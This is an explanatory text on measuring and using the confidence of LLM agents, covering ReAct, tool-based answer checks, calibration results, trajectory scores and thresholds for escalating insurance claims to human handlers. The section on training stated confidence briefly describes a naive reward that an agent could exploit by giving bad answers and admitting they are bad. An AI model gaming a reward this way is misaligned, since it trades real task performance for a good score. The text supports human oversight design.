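*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known way of combining reasoning with tools. The model alternates between thoughts and actions. A thought is a line of reasoning, which changes nothing outside the text. An action is a command that a program carries out. The program then adds the result, called an observation, to the text, and the model continues from there. For factual questions, the model could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on that page, or finish with an answer.

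The prompt contained a few trajectories that the researchers had written as examples. One of them works out whether *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women* started first, roughly as follows:

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the starting dates of both magazines | Search for *Arthur's Magazine* | A literary periodical, 1844–1846 |
| 2 | That one started in 1844, so I need the other date | Search for *First for Women* | A magazine that started in 1989 |
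| 3 | 1844 is earlier than 1989 | Finish with *Arthur's Magazine* | None |

A reader can see that the dates came from Wikipedia and the comparison from the model. But ReAct, which Yao and colleagues built to improve task performance, doesn't output a confidence score. Its trajectories end in the same "finish" command whether the answer is right or wrong.

The ReAct paper's results with Google's PaLM model are now of historical interest. The table shows the share of correct answers on HotpotQA and on FEVER, where the model must decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or contains too little information to judge it.

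| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of reasoning, no tools | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Self-consistency, 21 samples | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| ReAct first, then self-consistency | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| Self-consistency first, then ReAct | 34.2% | 64.6% |

On HotpotQA, ReAct by itself did slightly worse than a single chain of reasoning from memory. In the samples of failed runs that the researchers read, invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures without tools and none of the ReAct failures. But 47% of the ReAct failures were reasoning errors, including loops in which the model repeated the same step, and another 23% followed searches that returned nothing useful.

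The paper's largest gain, 34 percentage points, came on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The best of six ReAct prompts succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 37% for the best run of an older trained agent. The average over the six prompts was 57%. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later disputed that alternating thoughts and actions explains such gains, and attributed them to how closely the examples in the prompt resemble the test tasks.

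### When to switch between voting and tools

The last two rows of the table combine ReAct with self-consistency, the vote over repeated samples. Each combination has its own switching rule:

1. **ReAct first.** If the model has not finished within seven steps on HotpotQA, or five on FEVER, take a vote over samples without tools.
2. **Self-consistency first.** If the most common answer has fewer than half the votes, discard the vote and start a ReAct run.

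Both rules treat something observable as a sign of uncertainty. The first uses a run's failure to finish, which Lin and colleagues found can be informative. In an experiment for their survey of uncertainty in agents, they ran a newer ReAct agent on 300 HotpotQA questions with a limit of six steps. It was right in 77% of the runs that took three steps, but in only 13% of the 15 runs that reached the limit.

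The second rule sets a threshold of 0.5 on the agreement score. With 21 samples, the model uses its tools if the leading answer has ten votes or fewer. Both combinations needed only three to five samples to match the accuracy of ordinary self-consistency with 21, so they also saved computation.

The second rule would be of little use to the insurer. If the model has to choose between "covered" and "excluded", one of the two always gets at least half the votes, so the rule never triggers the tools. With more labels the rule can work, but neither a 7–2–1 split on the ceiling claim nor a self-consistent error would trigger a search. The insurer would do better to run its checks on every claim.

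### Checking an answer after the model has given it

In ReAct, the tools help to produce the answer. A program can also use them afterwards, to test an answer that already exists:

1. Split the answer into separate statements.
2. Choose a check for each one, such as a search for a fact or a short program for a sum.
3. Run the check without showing the expected result to whatever carries it out.
4. Compare the result with the statement, and record a match, a mismatch or no result.

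The model's note on the ceiling claim might produce these records:

| Statement in the note | Check | Result | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The repairs cost £1,820 | Code adds invoices of £1,150, £420 and £150 | £1,720 | Mismatch |
| The policy was in force on 3 March | Code compares the dates | In force | Match |
| The policy covers sudden escape of water | Search of the policy | Section 2 | Match |
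| A pipe burst on 3 March | Search for plumbing work in March | Nothing found | No result |

A simple rule flags the note if any statement has a mismatch or no result. The program should distinguish between the two, because the handler must deal with them differently. The wrong total takes a minute to correct. The missing plumbing record may mean that no pipe burst in March, or only that the plumber has not sent an invoice.

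In this check, the program searches for evidence itself, whereas a support score tests a statement against the source the model cited. The wording of the search therefore matters. A search for "burst pipe" would find the earlier claim and appear to confirm the statement, but a search for all plumbing work at the address in March would not.

A check is also less useful if it shares the answer's mistakes. Suppose the model misreads an invoice of £150 as £250. If it then writes the checking program with the same wrong amount, the code returns £1,820 and the note passes. A program that takes the amounts directly from the payments system would catch the error.

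A flag is a confidence score with only two values, so the earlier formula for two samples also gives its AUROC. If 95% of the correct notes and 20% of the wrong ones pass the checks, the AUROC is $(1 + 0.95 - 0.20)/2$, or about 0.88. The insurer can measure both percentages on settled claims.

Tool checks suit programming best because programs can be run. Lin and colleagues point out that tests and type checkers can partly determine whether a coding agent's step was right, so that part doesn't have to be estimated from the model. An insurance coverage decision has no equivalent test, because running code cannot establish whether the damage was sudden.

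The rest of the system determines what happens to a flag. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, illustrate this with an imagined assistant that answers staff questions about company policy. An employee asks whether a contractor's laptop can go through the travel budget. The search finds rules about employees but little about contractors, so the system can search again before it drafts an answer. A separate verifier then checks the draft, and the system uses the result to decide whether to release the answer or hold it for a human reviewer. Xia and colleagues warn that if one component fails to pass a signal on, later oversight cannot restore it. If the insurer's program sends the handler only the finished note, the record of the missing plumbing invoice is lost.

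### How search and code affect stated confidence

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *The Confidence Dichotomy* that whether tool use helps an agent detect its own errors depends on the tool. They tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, in three set-ups: without tools, with a prompt explaining how to use a tool, and after reinforcement learning that rewarded good tool use. The tools were web-style search for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics.

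The table shows the model's average stated confidence on questions that it answered wrongly in all three set-ups. Lower is better.

| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool, by prompt | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
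| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the feedback explains the difference. Faulty code often produces an error message, which is evidence that something went wrong. A search nearly always returns some text, which tends to share words with the question whether or not it contains the answer. The model may then become more confident just because it has searched.

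The experiment does not test that explanation. The search questions were all factual and the code questions all mathematical, so the subject could account for some of the difference. Prompting the model to use code also reduced its accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.4% to 48.6%, which suggests that it used the tool badly and that its low confidence may have been justified. But poor tool use cannot fully explain the low confidence, because after training the model's accuracy rose to 77.0% while its confidence in wrong answers fell further.

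The improvement from code was also modest. Even the lowest stated confidence in the table is 87%, for answers that were all wrong. Lower confidence in wrong answers helps a reviewer only if confidence in right answers stays higher. On AIME 2024, the trained code agent's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.489), and on MATH-500 it did somewhat better (0.622).

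### Training an agent to state its confidence better

Xuan and colleagues' remedy is to reward the agent for its stated confidence as well as for its answer. Let $q$ be the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. An obvious reward gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error of the confidence:

$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The trouble is that a right answer with zero confidence earns 0, and so does a wrong answer with zero confidence. An agent can therefore avoid every penalty by giving bad answers and admitting that they are bad. Their own version keeps the two cases apart:

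$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\big(1-(1-q)^2\big) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\beta_2\, q^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set the weight of the confidence. If both are 1, a right answer scores 1.99 at a confidence of 0.9 and 1.75 at 0.5, while a wrong answer scores −0.81 and −0.25 at the same confidences. A right answer always scores at least 1, and a wrong one at most 0.

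The results for the small Qwen model with search on Natural Questions show why the separation matters:

| Reward during training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Simple squared error | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 |
| Separated reward | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 |

The agent in the second row is right only half as often as the others, although it is by far the best when judged by its confidence scores alone. The separated reward kept accuracy up and clearly improved both measures, although an ECE of 0.303 is still poor. On factual questions that differed from the training data, it reduced ECE from 0.610 to 0.192. It also helped code agents, but on AIME 2024 their ECE fell only from 0.692 to 0.573.

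The models in these experiments had 3 to 7 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether search inflates the confidence of much larger models in the same way. The remedy also requires control over the model's training, which insurers using a commercial service rarely have. They should at least reset any threshold for stated confidence after giving the model a search tool.

### Ten steps at 95%

Suppose an agent handles the ceiling claim in ten steps, from finding the policy to drafting the payment letter. Each step succeeds 95% of the time, and any failed step makes the result wrong. If the failures are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability $0.95^{10}$, about 60%.

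Failures are rarely independent, and the true figure could be anything from 50% to 95%. Imagine 100 claims, with each step failing on five of them. If all ten steps fail on the same five claims, perhaps because those files are illegible, the other 95 succeed. If every step fails on a different five, 50 claims fail. In general, for steps with success rates $p_t$, the success rate $R$ of the whole task lies between two limits:

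$$\max\Big(0,\; 1-\sum_t (1-p_t)\Big) \;\le\; R \;\le\; \min_t\, p_t$$

An agent that states 95% confidence at every step would be perfectly calibrated in all of these cases. Lin and colleagues conclude more generally that good calibration at each step does not guarantee it for the whole trajectory. Calibration at each step does not show how the errors depend on one another.

They measured this dependence in ALFWorld, where a built-in planner can calculate how many moves remain to the goal. They counted a step as correct if it did not take the agent further from the goal. For the open model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps, which assumes that errors are independent, predicted that 49% of runs would have no errors by that point, but 62% had none. At 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%. More runs than predicted were free of errors because the errors clustered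 in certain runs.

Multiplying the success rates therefore gave too low an estimate. Multiplying an agent's *stated* confidences can easily give too high an estimate, because small exaggerations compound. If the agent states 95% at each of ten steps and the real rate is 85%, the product is 60%, but independent steps would all succeed only 20% of the time. Lin and colleagues saw this happen in chains of four unrelated questions, where the ECE rose from between 0.16 and 0.20 for single answers to between 0.36 and 0.53 for the product over a chain.

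The calculation also assumes that a failed step cannot be corrected. Many agents can retry a search or reopen a file, so a count of wrong steps is less informative for them than for a process that can't recover from errors.

### What an agent's confidence shows during a run

Alternatively, a developer can ask the agent at every step how likely it is to succeed in the end. Lin and colleagues did this with four combinations of model and task. The HotpotQA runs had at most six steps and the ALFWorld runs at most 50. The table compares the agents' average forecast at a given step with the success rate of the runs still going at that step. A positive number means overconfidence.

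| Agent and task | Runs that succeeded | Gap in early steps | Gap in late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 71.7% | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 31.7% | +0.30 | +0.83 |

Every agent became more overconfident towards the end. Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 forecasts, but the others are based on more. Overconfidence probably grows partly because successful runs finish early, leaving mostly failing runs, and the agents do not lower their forecasts enough to match. A single calibration figure for all steps would hide this change. For Qwen2.5-32B, that figure was 0.125 because early underconfidence partly cancelled late overconfidence.

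A stronger model does not necessarily give more reliable forecasts. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more HotpotQA questions than Qwen2.5-32B, but its forecasts were worse calibrated, with an overall error of 0.248.

Lin and colleagues then compared the forecasts with a simple baseline that predicts success only from the number of steps taken so far. In ALFWorld, the step count had an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.768 for Llama, while the agents' own forecasts scored 0.533 and 0.293. Llama's forecasts were worse than chance because it tended to predict a higher chance of success in the runs that failed. On HotpotQA, Gemini's forecasts ranked the runs better than the step count, which was no better than chance because nearly all of Gemini's runs were short. For Qwen2.5-32B, the difference was too small to tell which was better.

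Recalibrating the forecasts did not solve the problem. It made Llama's forecasts almost perfectly calibrated by giving nearly the same number for every run, but their AUROC was then 0.498, about the same as chance. An insurer that wants to use an agent's running confidence should first check that it predicts outcomes better than a step count does on the insurer's own claims.

The same agents also stated their confidence in each action. In ALFWorld, these figures erred in the opposite direction from the forecast and were too low on average throughout the run. Using either the forecast or the step confidence to correct the other would therefore make it worse.

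### Scoring the whole run

More information is available once a run has ended. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, adapted several familiar scores to whole trajectories and compared them using five models, from Qwen2.5-7B to MiniMax-M3. The models worked on four sets of tasks that require tools, such as changing a flight or solving a phone customer's problem. For the scores based on agreement, they ran each task three more times.

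One of these scores compares the tools used in two runs. It divides the number of tools used in both runs by the number used in at least one. Suppose one run on the ceiling claim opens the policy, opens the notes and pays, while another opens the policy, opens the notes, requests a plumber's report and refers the claim. They share two tools out of five, so the score is 0.4. Another method has a second model read both transcripts and decide whether they reach the same outcome.

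| Basis of the score | Extra work per task | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the agent's actions | None | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| The agent's assessment of its own transcript | One model call | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement between closing messages | Three runs, plus an NLI model | 0.603 | 0.832 |
| Agreement between actions | Three runs | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Agreement between outcomes, judged by a model | Three runs and three model calls | 0.686 | 0.868 |

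Agreement between actions performed best on average, but only slightly better than self-assessment, which used a small fraction of the compute. The averages use the best variant of each method for each model and task, which favors methods with many variants. Token probabilities had the most variants and still performed poorly. Their results also varied widely with how they were calculated. For Qwen3.5-9B on telephone support, averaging a score over all turns gave an AUROC of 0.73, while using only the first turn gave 0.23.

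Closing messages worked poorly because an agent's last message is only its own report of what it did. Two runs can both end with "Your claim has been settled" after paying different amounts. One common self-assessment method also did poorly in some cases, with scores from 0.23 to 0.66 on airline tasks. The judge of outcomes scored 0.34 for GPT-4o-mini on telephone support, where the agent succeeded in only 11% of its runs, so most comparisons were between two failed runs. With 50 to 200 tasks per set, many of the differences in the table are within the margin of error.

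A trained score can do better with enough labelled runs. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (*Agentic Confidence Calibration*, 2026) computed 48 features from the token probabilities of each run, such as how confidence changed between steps and how unstable it was within each step. They then used logistic regression to turn the features into a probability of success. The table compares their better version with the agent's stated confidence on three sets of questions, of which HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is the hardest.

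| Questions | Stated confidence, ECE | Trained score, ECE | Stated confidence, AUROC | Trained score, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

Most of the benefit on HLE was in calibration, while the ranking of the runs barely improved. The method also needs token probabilities.

When only stated confidence is available, a developer has to get a single score from the values the agent states at each step. If an agent states 0.90, 0.60 and 0.95 over three steps, the last value is 0.95, the average 0.82 and the lowest 0.60. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) compared these choices. For an ordinary ReAct agent in ALFWorld, the ECE was 0.306 with the last value, 0.286 with the average and 0.255 with the lowest. In a simulated online shop, the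 three were almost equal, at 0.33 to 0.34. Using the lowest value makes sense when one bad step can spoil the task, but it did not make the agent well calibrated.

A different approach models how runs develop. Lin and colleagues describe a method by Tran-Truong and Le that assigns each moment of a run to a state, and estimates from past runs how often the agent moves from one state to another. Suppose there are two states, "progressing" and "stuck". At each step, a progressing agent stays as it is with probability 0.60, gets stuck with 0.10, succeeds with 0.25 and fails with 0.05. A stuck agent recovers with probability 0.20, stays stuck with 0.50, succeeds with 0.05 and fails with 0.25. The chances of eventual success, $r_P$ and $r_S$, then satisfy

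$$r_P = 0.60\,r_P + 0.10\,r_S + 0.25, \qquad r_S = 0.20\,r_P + 0.50\,r_S + 0.05$$

The solution is 72% for a progressing agent and 39% for a stuck one. These figures are available while the agent is still working, unlike a score that needs the finished transcript. Their accuracy depends on how well the states are chosen, and a program has to be able to recognise when an agent is "stuck", such as after three searches in a row with no new document.

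### When a warning comes too late

All of Bouchard and Chauhan's scores require a completed run. If the insurer's agent only drafts a recommendation, a handler can still reject the draft after seeing a low score. If the agent has already sent the letter or released the money, the insurer can only use a low score to decide which payments to try to recover. Repeating the run to measure agreement could also cause harm, since three more runs with access to the payment system could mean three more payments. The insurer would have to do these runs on a copy of the file.

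Even within a run, an agent may make a serious error well before there is any sign of it. In Lin and colleagues' ALFWorld experiment, the first wrong step came on average 35% of the way through the run for Qwen3.5-9B and 20% for Llama. At that step, the agents stated an average confidence of about 85% in what they were doing. In roughly six out of ten of these runs, the agent later got back to a position as close to the goal as before the error, but only 10% of Qwen's runs and 8% of Llama's eventually succeeded.

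Lin and colleagues conclude that the agents used up their remaining steps repairing the damage. But the figures would look much the same if the agents made early errors on tasks they could not solve anyway. In that case, an earlier warning would save time but would not help the agents complete the task. Either way, little time is left to act if the predicted chance of success falls only near step 50.

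Some systems therefore respond to doubt as it arises. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, the agent states its confidence and its reasons for doubt before each action. If the confidence falls below a threshold, usually 0.8 or higher, the system holds the action back and asks the agent to address those reasons. The agent makes three new proposals, and the system scores each distinct action by adding the confidences stated for it and dividing by three. If two proposals are to request a plumber's report, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and one is to pay, with 0.95, the system chooses the report because it scores 0.57 and paying scores 0.32. In ALFWorld, the full system reduced the ECE of the lowest stated confidence from 0.255 to 0.093.

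This works only if the agent reports low confidence when it makes an error. Its confidence averaged 0.85 at the first error, so a threshold of 0.8 would probably have missed many of those errors, while a threshold of 0.95 might also have interrupted many sound steps.

The benefit of stopping also depends on what the agent is about to do, so it can differ between two runs that are equally likely to fail. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with sending an email to the wrong person. For the ceiling claim, the agent can read the policy, search the notes and add up the invoices without interruption because these steps are reversible. The search for plumbing work in March and the check on the total should come next, before the agent sends the letter or releases the payment.

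## How is a confidence score turned into a rule for human review?

If a handler checked every payment before it went out, the insurer would catch many errors but lose most of the time the model was meant to save. It needs a rule that uses each claim's score to decide whether to apply the model's decision automatically or send the claim to a handler (escalation). The right rule depends on the score, the cost of an error and how much of that cost a review can recover.

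### The break-even point

Let $p$ be the probability that the model's decision is right, $L$ the loss from a wrong decision, $c$ the cost of a review and $r$ the probability that the reviewer corrects a wrong decision. Without review, the expected loss is $(1-p)L$. With review, the insurer pays $c$ and still suffers the loss when the reviewer misses an error, so the expected total is $c + (1-p)(1-r)L$. Review is the cheaper option when

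$$(1-p)\,r\,L > c, \qquad \text{that is, when} \quad p < 1 - \frac{c}{rL}$$

Suppose a review costs £5, a wrong decision costs £200 and handlers correct 80% of the wrong decisions they see. The threshold is then $1 - 5/160$, or about 97%, and every claim below it should go to a handler. The threshold is this high because a review is so cheap compared with an error. Other values give quite different rules:

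| Loss from a wrong decision | Errors that reviewers correct | Review if confidence is below |
|---|---|---|
| £20 | 80% | 69% |
| £200 | 40% | 94% |
| £200 | 80% | 97% |
| £200 | 100% | 97.5% |
| £2,000 | 80% | 99.7% |

If handlers miss more errors, the threshold falls, because each review is worth less. The insurer has to measure the correction rate, since people often catch fewer errors than their employers assume. Handlers can also overturn correct decisions. If they overturn 1% of the correct decisions they review, the threshold in the main example drops from 96.9% to 95.7%. The loss from an error may also depend on the decision. Wrongly refusing a claim could lead to a complaint and cost more than wrongly paying one, so "excluded" would need a higher threshold than "covered".

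In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive the same rule for a reviewer who corrects every error. They prove that if the confidence estimates are calibrated, $1 - c/L$ is the only threshold that minimises expected cost. They also prove that a constant bias in the estimates raises the cost, and a larger bias raises it more.

### What a miscalibrated score costs

The formula requires a probability, but most of the scores in the earlier sections are not probabilities. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was about 98% on answers that were right about 82% of the time. With a threshold of 97%, the insurer would accept these answers without review. It would save £5 on each one but lose an expected $0.18 \times 160 = £28.80$ that a review would have recovered.

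A score that is too low does less damage, because an unnecessary review never wastes more than £5.

With ten samples, the agreement score also cannot fall between 0.9 and 1, so a threshold of 0.97 accepts every unanimous answer and no others. The accepted answers include errors that all ten samples repeat.

### Letting the model decide when to escalate

A developer could instead tell the model to ask for help when it is unsure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models decide whether to ask for help, using records of real decisions such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations. Each prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for that kind of case. The model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers used these choices to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

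These implicit thresholds varied widely, even within model families. GPT-5-mini's was about 53% and GPT-5-nano's was 91%. Two models escalated so often that their estimated thresholds were above 100%.

The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as an escalation, which makes 75% the best threshold. The table shows how often each model made the right choice between acting and escalating.

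| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

After further training on worked examples, Qwen made the right choice almost every time. But the prompt already contained the accuracy figure, so the model only had to do a calculation that one line of code could do. Without that figure, it was right about 84% of the time. The insurer would do better to get a score from the model and keep the threshold in its own program, where it can see and change the rule.

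### Setting the threshold on settled claims

The insurer can avoid reading the score as a probability if it has enough settled claims. It runs the model on them, groups them by score and counts the errors in each group. Suppose 500 claims give the following results:

| Score | Claims | Wrong | Error rate | Loss that a review would prevent, per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 1 | 200 | 4 | 2% | £3.20 |
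| 0.97 to 0.99 | 150 | 9 | 6% | £9.60 |
| 0.90 to 0.97 | 100 | 15 | 15% | £24.00 |
| Below 0.90 | 50 | 20 | 40% | £64.00 |

Despite their high scores, the 150 claims in the second row contain enough errors to justify review. Reviewing them would cost £750 and prevent £1,440 in losses, so the threshold should be 0.99.

Four errors in 200 claims are weak evidence, however, because the true error rate in the top group could plausibly be from 0.5% to 5%, a range that includes the break-even rate of 3.1%. The result will also look too good if the insurer tries many thresholds and reports the cheapest result from the same claims. It should choose the threshold on one set of claims and check it on another. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its acceptance thresholds on held-out data in this way, but does not claim a formal guarantee on the resulting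 error rate.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal methods add such a guarantee. In the retrieval experiments, conformal prediction returned a set of options that would contain the right answer about 90% of the time. The insurer needs a limit on the error rate among the claims it accepts, which *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out that ordinary acceptance thresholds do not generally provide. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses a procedure with four steps:

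1. Choose a target error rate $\alpha$ and an acceptable chance $\delta$ of missing it.
2. Start with a very strict threshold, and find the error rate $\hat R$ among the $n$ calibration cases that it accepts.
3. Add a safety margin to $\hat R$ and compare the total with the target:

$$\hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} \le \alpha$$

4. If the threshold passes, try a slightly lower one. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

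The method guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that the long-run error rate among accepted cases will not exceed $\alpha$. If a hundred insurers each calibrated a threshold on their own random sample of claims with $\delta = 0.1$, no more than about ten should get a threshold that lets the error rate exceed $\alpha$.

The safety margin is large for small samples. For the 200 claims in the top group it is 8.7 percentage points, so an observed error rate of 2% cannot support a target of 5%. Meeting the target would take about 1,660 accepted claims with the same error rate. Other tests, such as an exact test, need less data. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of four or fewer errors in 200 claims would be 2.6%. The exact test therefore supports the 5% target, as long as the insurer chose the threshold in advance. It does not support the break-even rate of 3.1%, because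 the chance of four or fewer errors at that rate would be 25%.

*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) bases its method on this exact test. One model proposes an answer and another scores it. If the score is too low, the first model revises the answer, up to a fixed number of rounds. Experts mark a pilot set of answers that passed, and the method then tests every combination of threshold and round limit, using a stricter standard because it tests many combinations. Among those that pass, it picks the one that would release the most answers.

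With a tolerance of 5%, the share of financial-report questions answered automatically rose from 2.5% to 24.2% as the experts marked more answers. About three quarters of the questions still went to the experts. The error rate among released answers stayed around 1.2%. Simpler rules that released an answer after several high scores either exceeded the 5% tolerance or released at most 1.3% of answers. Repeated approval from a second model can evidently be as misleading as repeated agreement between samples.

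The number of expert judgements needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true error rate and the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5%, a true rate of 4% requires roughly four times as many judgements as a true rate of 3%. Cho and Sun prove that no other method can improve on this relationship in general.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies to the average error rate across all accepted claims. Suppose the insurer accepts 950 storm claims with an error rate of 1% and 50 escape-of-water claims with an error rate of 40%. The overall rate is just under 3%, which meets a 5% target even though the escape-of-water decisions are little better than guesses. Calibrating each type of claim separately would reveal this, but each type would need its own sample of settled claims.

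For the same reason, a target for the average error rate can lead to a different decision from the break-even rule. The top two groups of settled claims together contain 13 errors in 350, or 3.7%, which is below 5%, but reviewing the second group would still save money.

Some targets are also out of reach without a lot of review. If the model is wrong on a share $\mu$ of all cases and $\mu$ is above the target, the insurer must send at least

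$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

of the cases to people, even with a score that ranks every error last. Kotte gives the example of a large open model with an error rate of 24% at finding names in news text. A 10% target would require people to handle at least 15.6% of the texts. Real scores rank errors imperfectly, so the actual share is higher. In tests of six open models on eight datasets, Kotte could certify only 7% to 11% of 716 combinations at strict targets, depending on the safety margin, mostly because the models made too many errors to begin with. The agreement score ranked outputs better than the other scores on seven of the eight datasets.

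The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases. When Kotte calibrated on one dataset and applied the threshold to another, the error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 trials. The test was severe, since the models were wrong on at least 40% of the new cases. A version that adjusts its threshold after each result also missed the target in 14 trials. That result is weak evidence about adaptive methods in general, because the paper's formula loosens the threshold after an error, which may be a misprint. A third version met the target in all 16 trials, but it required feedback on whether each output was right, including those it had withheld.

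The insurer's new cases could stop resembling its old ones after a flood, a change in policy wording or an update to the model. Each of these is a reason to recalibrate, and until the insurer does, it cannot rely on the old threshold or its guarantee.

### Learning when to escalate from several signals

A developer who has labelled cases can also train a program to predict errors from several signals at once. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) did this for content moderation, where a model decides whether a post breaks a platform's rules. Besides yes and no, the model could answer that the evidence was inconclusive or that the rule did not clearly cover the case. The program combined these two flags with the probabilities of the answer tokens and the model's verbalised confidence. The researchers left out repeated sampling because they considered it too expensive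 at the scale of a large platform.

The program is a ridge regression. If $f_i$ is the list of signals for case $i$ and $z_i$ is 1 when the model was right and 0 when it was wrong, it finds the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(z_i - (w \cdot f_i + b)\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The last term keeps the weights small, which helps when several signals carry nearly the same information. A further step converts the output into a probability. The table compares this score's AUROC with that of the best single token-probability score for four of the nine models.

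| Model | Text, single score | Text, learned score | Video, single score | Video, learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.836 | 0.935 | 0.840 | 0.887 |
| GPT-4o | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.850 | 0.844 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.822 | 0.876 | 0.752 | 0.683 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.900 | 0.921 | 0.743 | 0.738 |

The learned score was better on text for every model tested, sometimes only slightly. On video it helped some models and hurt others. One likely reason is that the video program had only about 800 training examples, compared with 3,500 for text.

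Bachar and colleagues report large savings from the learned score. For GPT-4o mini on text, it cut the cost from $132 with the best single score to $38. But their formula adds a loss for each missed error and subtracts the same loss for each error caught, so it counts the benefit of a catch twice. With each loss counted once, their figures imply a cost of roughly $220 for the single score and $120 for the learned one, compared with $127 for trusting the model every time. The learned score is still much better than the single one, but it saves little compared with having no review.

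That is mainly because a review in this study cost 64% as much as an error, so escalation is worthwhile only if at least 64% of the escalated outputs are wrong. With the insurer's costs, the threshold is about 3%, so even a mediocre score can make review worthwhile.

The two flags may be the most useful part for an insurer because they show what to do next. If the file lacks evidence, a handler can ask for the plumber's report. If the policy wording does not settle the question, the insurer needs a decision it can also apply to later claims.

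### Using earlier reviews as evidence

Handlers' past decisions show which kinds of claim the model gets wrong. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb used this idea to check GPT-5-mini's reading of cancer records. The model divided each patient's treatment into numbered stages, called lines of therapy. At every change of drugs, it had to decide whether a new line had begun, which depends on the study's definition and often on intentions that nobody wrote down.

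The errors clustered in a few situations. Changes involving a stem-cell transplant made up 9% of all changes but 34% of the errors. Switches to a different class of drug made up 63% of changes and only 5% of errors. The model's stated confidence hardly reflected these differences, since it was at least 8 out of 10 for 96% of its decisions.

The method groups similar changes and estimates the chance of error from the physicians' decisions so far. In insurance terms, take water claims at addresses with an earlier water claim. Suppose handlers have decided eight of these and found five covered. The method adds one imaginary case on each side, which gives $(5+1)/(8+2) = 0.6$ as the chance that such a claim is covered. If the model now decides "covered", the starting estimate of its chance of error, $\pi$, is 0.4. The method then looks at the $m$ times the model made the same decision in this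 group, of which handlers overturned $e$:

$$\hat p_{\text{error}} = \frac{e + 4\pi}{m + 4}$$

If handlers overturned three of six "covered" decisions, the estimate is $(3 + 1.6)/10 = 0.46$. The claim goes near the front of the queue even if the model outputs a confidence of 98%. As reviews accumulate, the observed rate gains weight relative to the starting estimate. For a patient with several changes of treatment, the method multiplies together the probabilities that each decision is right.

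Oni and colleagues simulated the review on 136 patients whose records physicians had already checked, drawing 100 samples of 100 patients. They measured how many patients physicians would have to review before errors remained in only 5% of the whole group.

| Order of review | Patients reviewed |
|---|---|
| Random | 81.9% |
| Lowest stated confidence first | 62.2% |
| Least support from earlier decisions first | 44.6% |
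| Only patients with errors | 29.8% |

Using earlier decisions therefore reduced the review work by 28% compared with using stated confidence. The 5% figure covers all patients, including those whose records the physicians had corrected. About 9% of the patients whose records nobody had reviewed still had an error.

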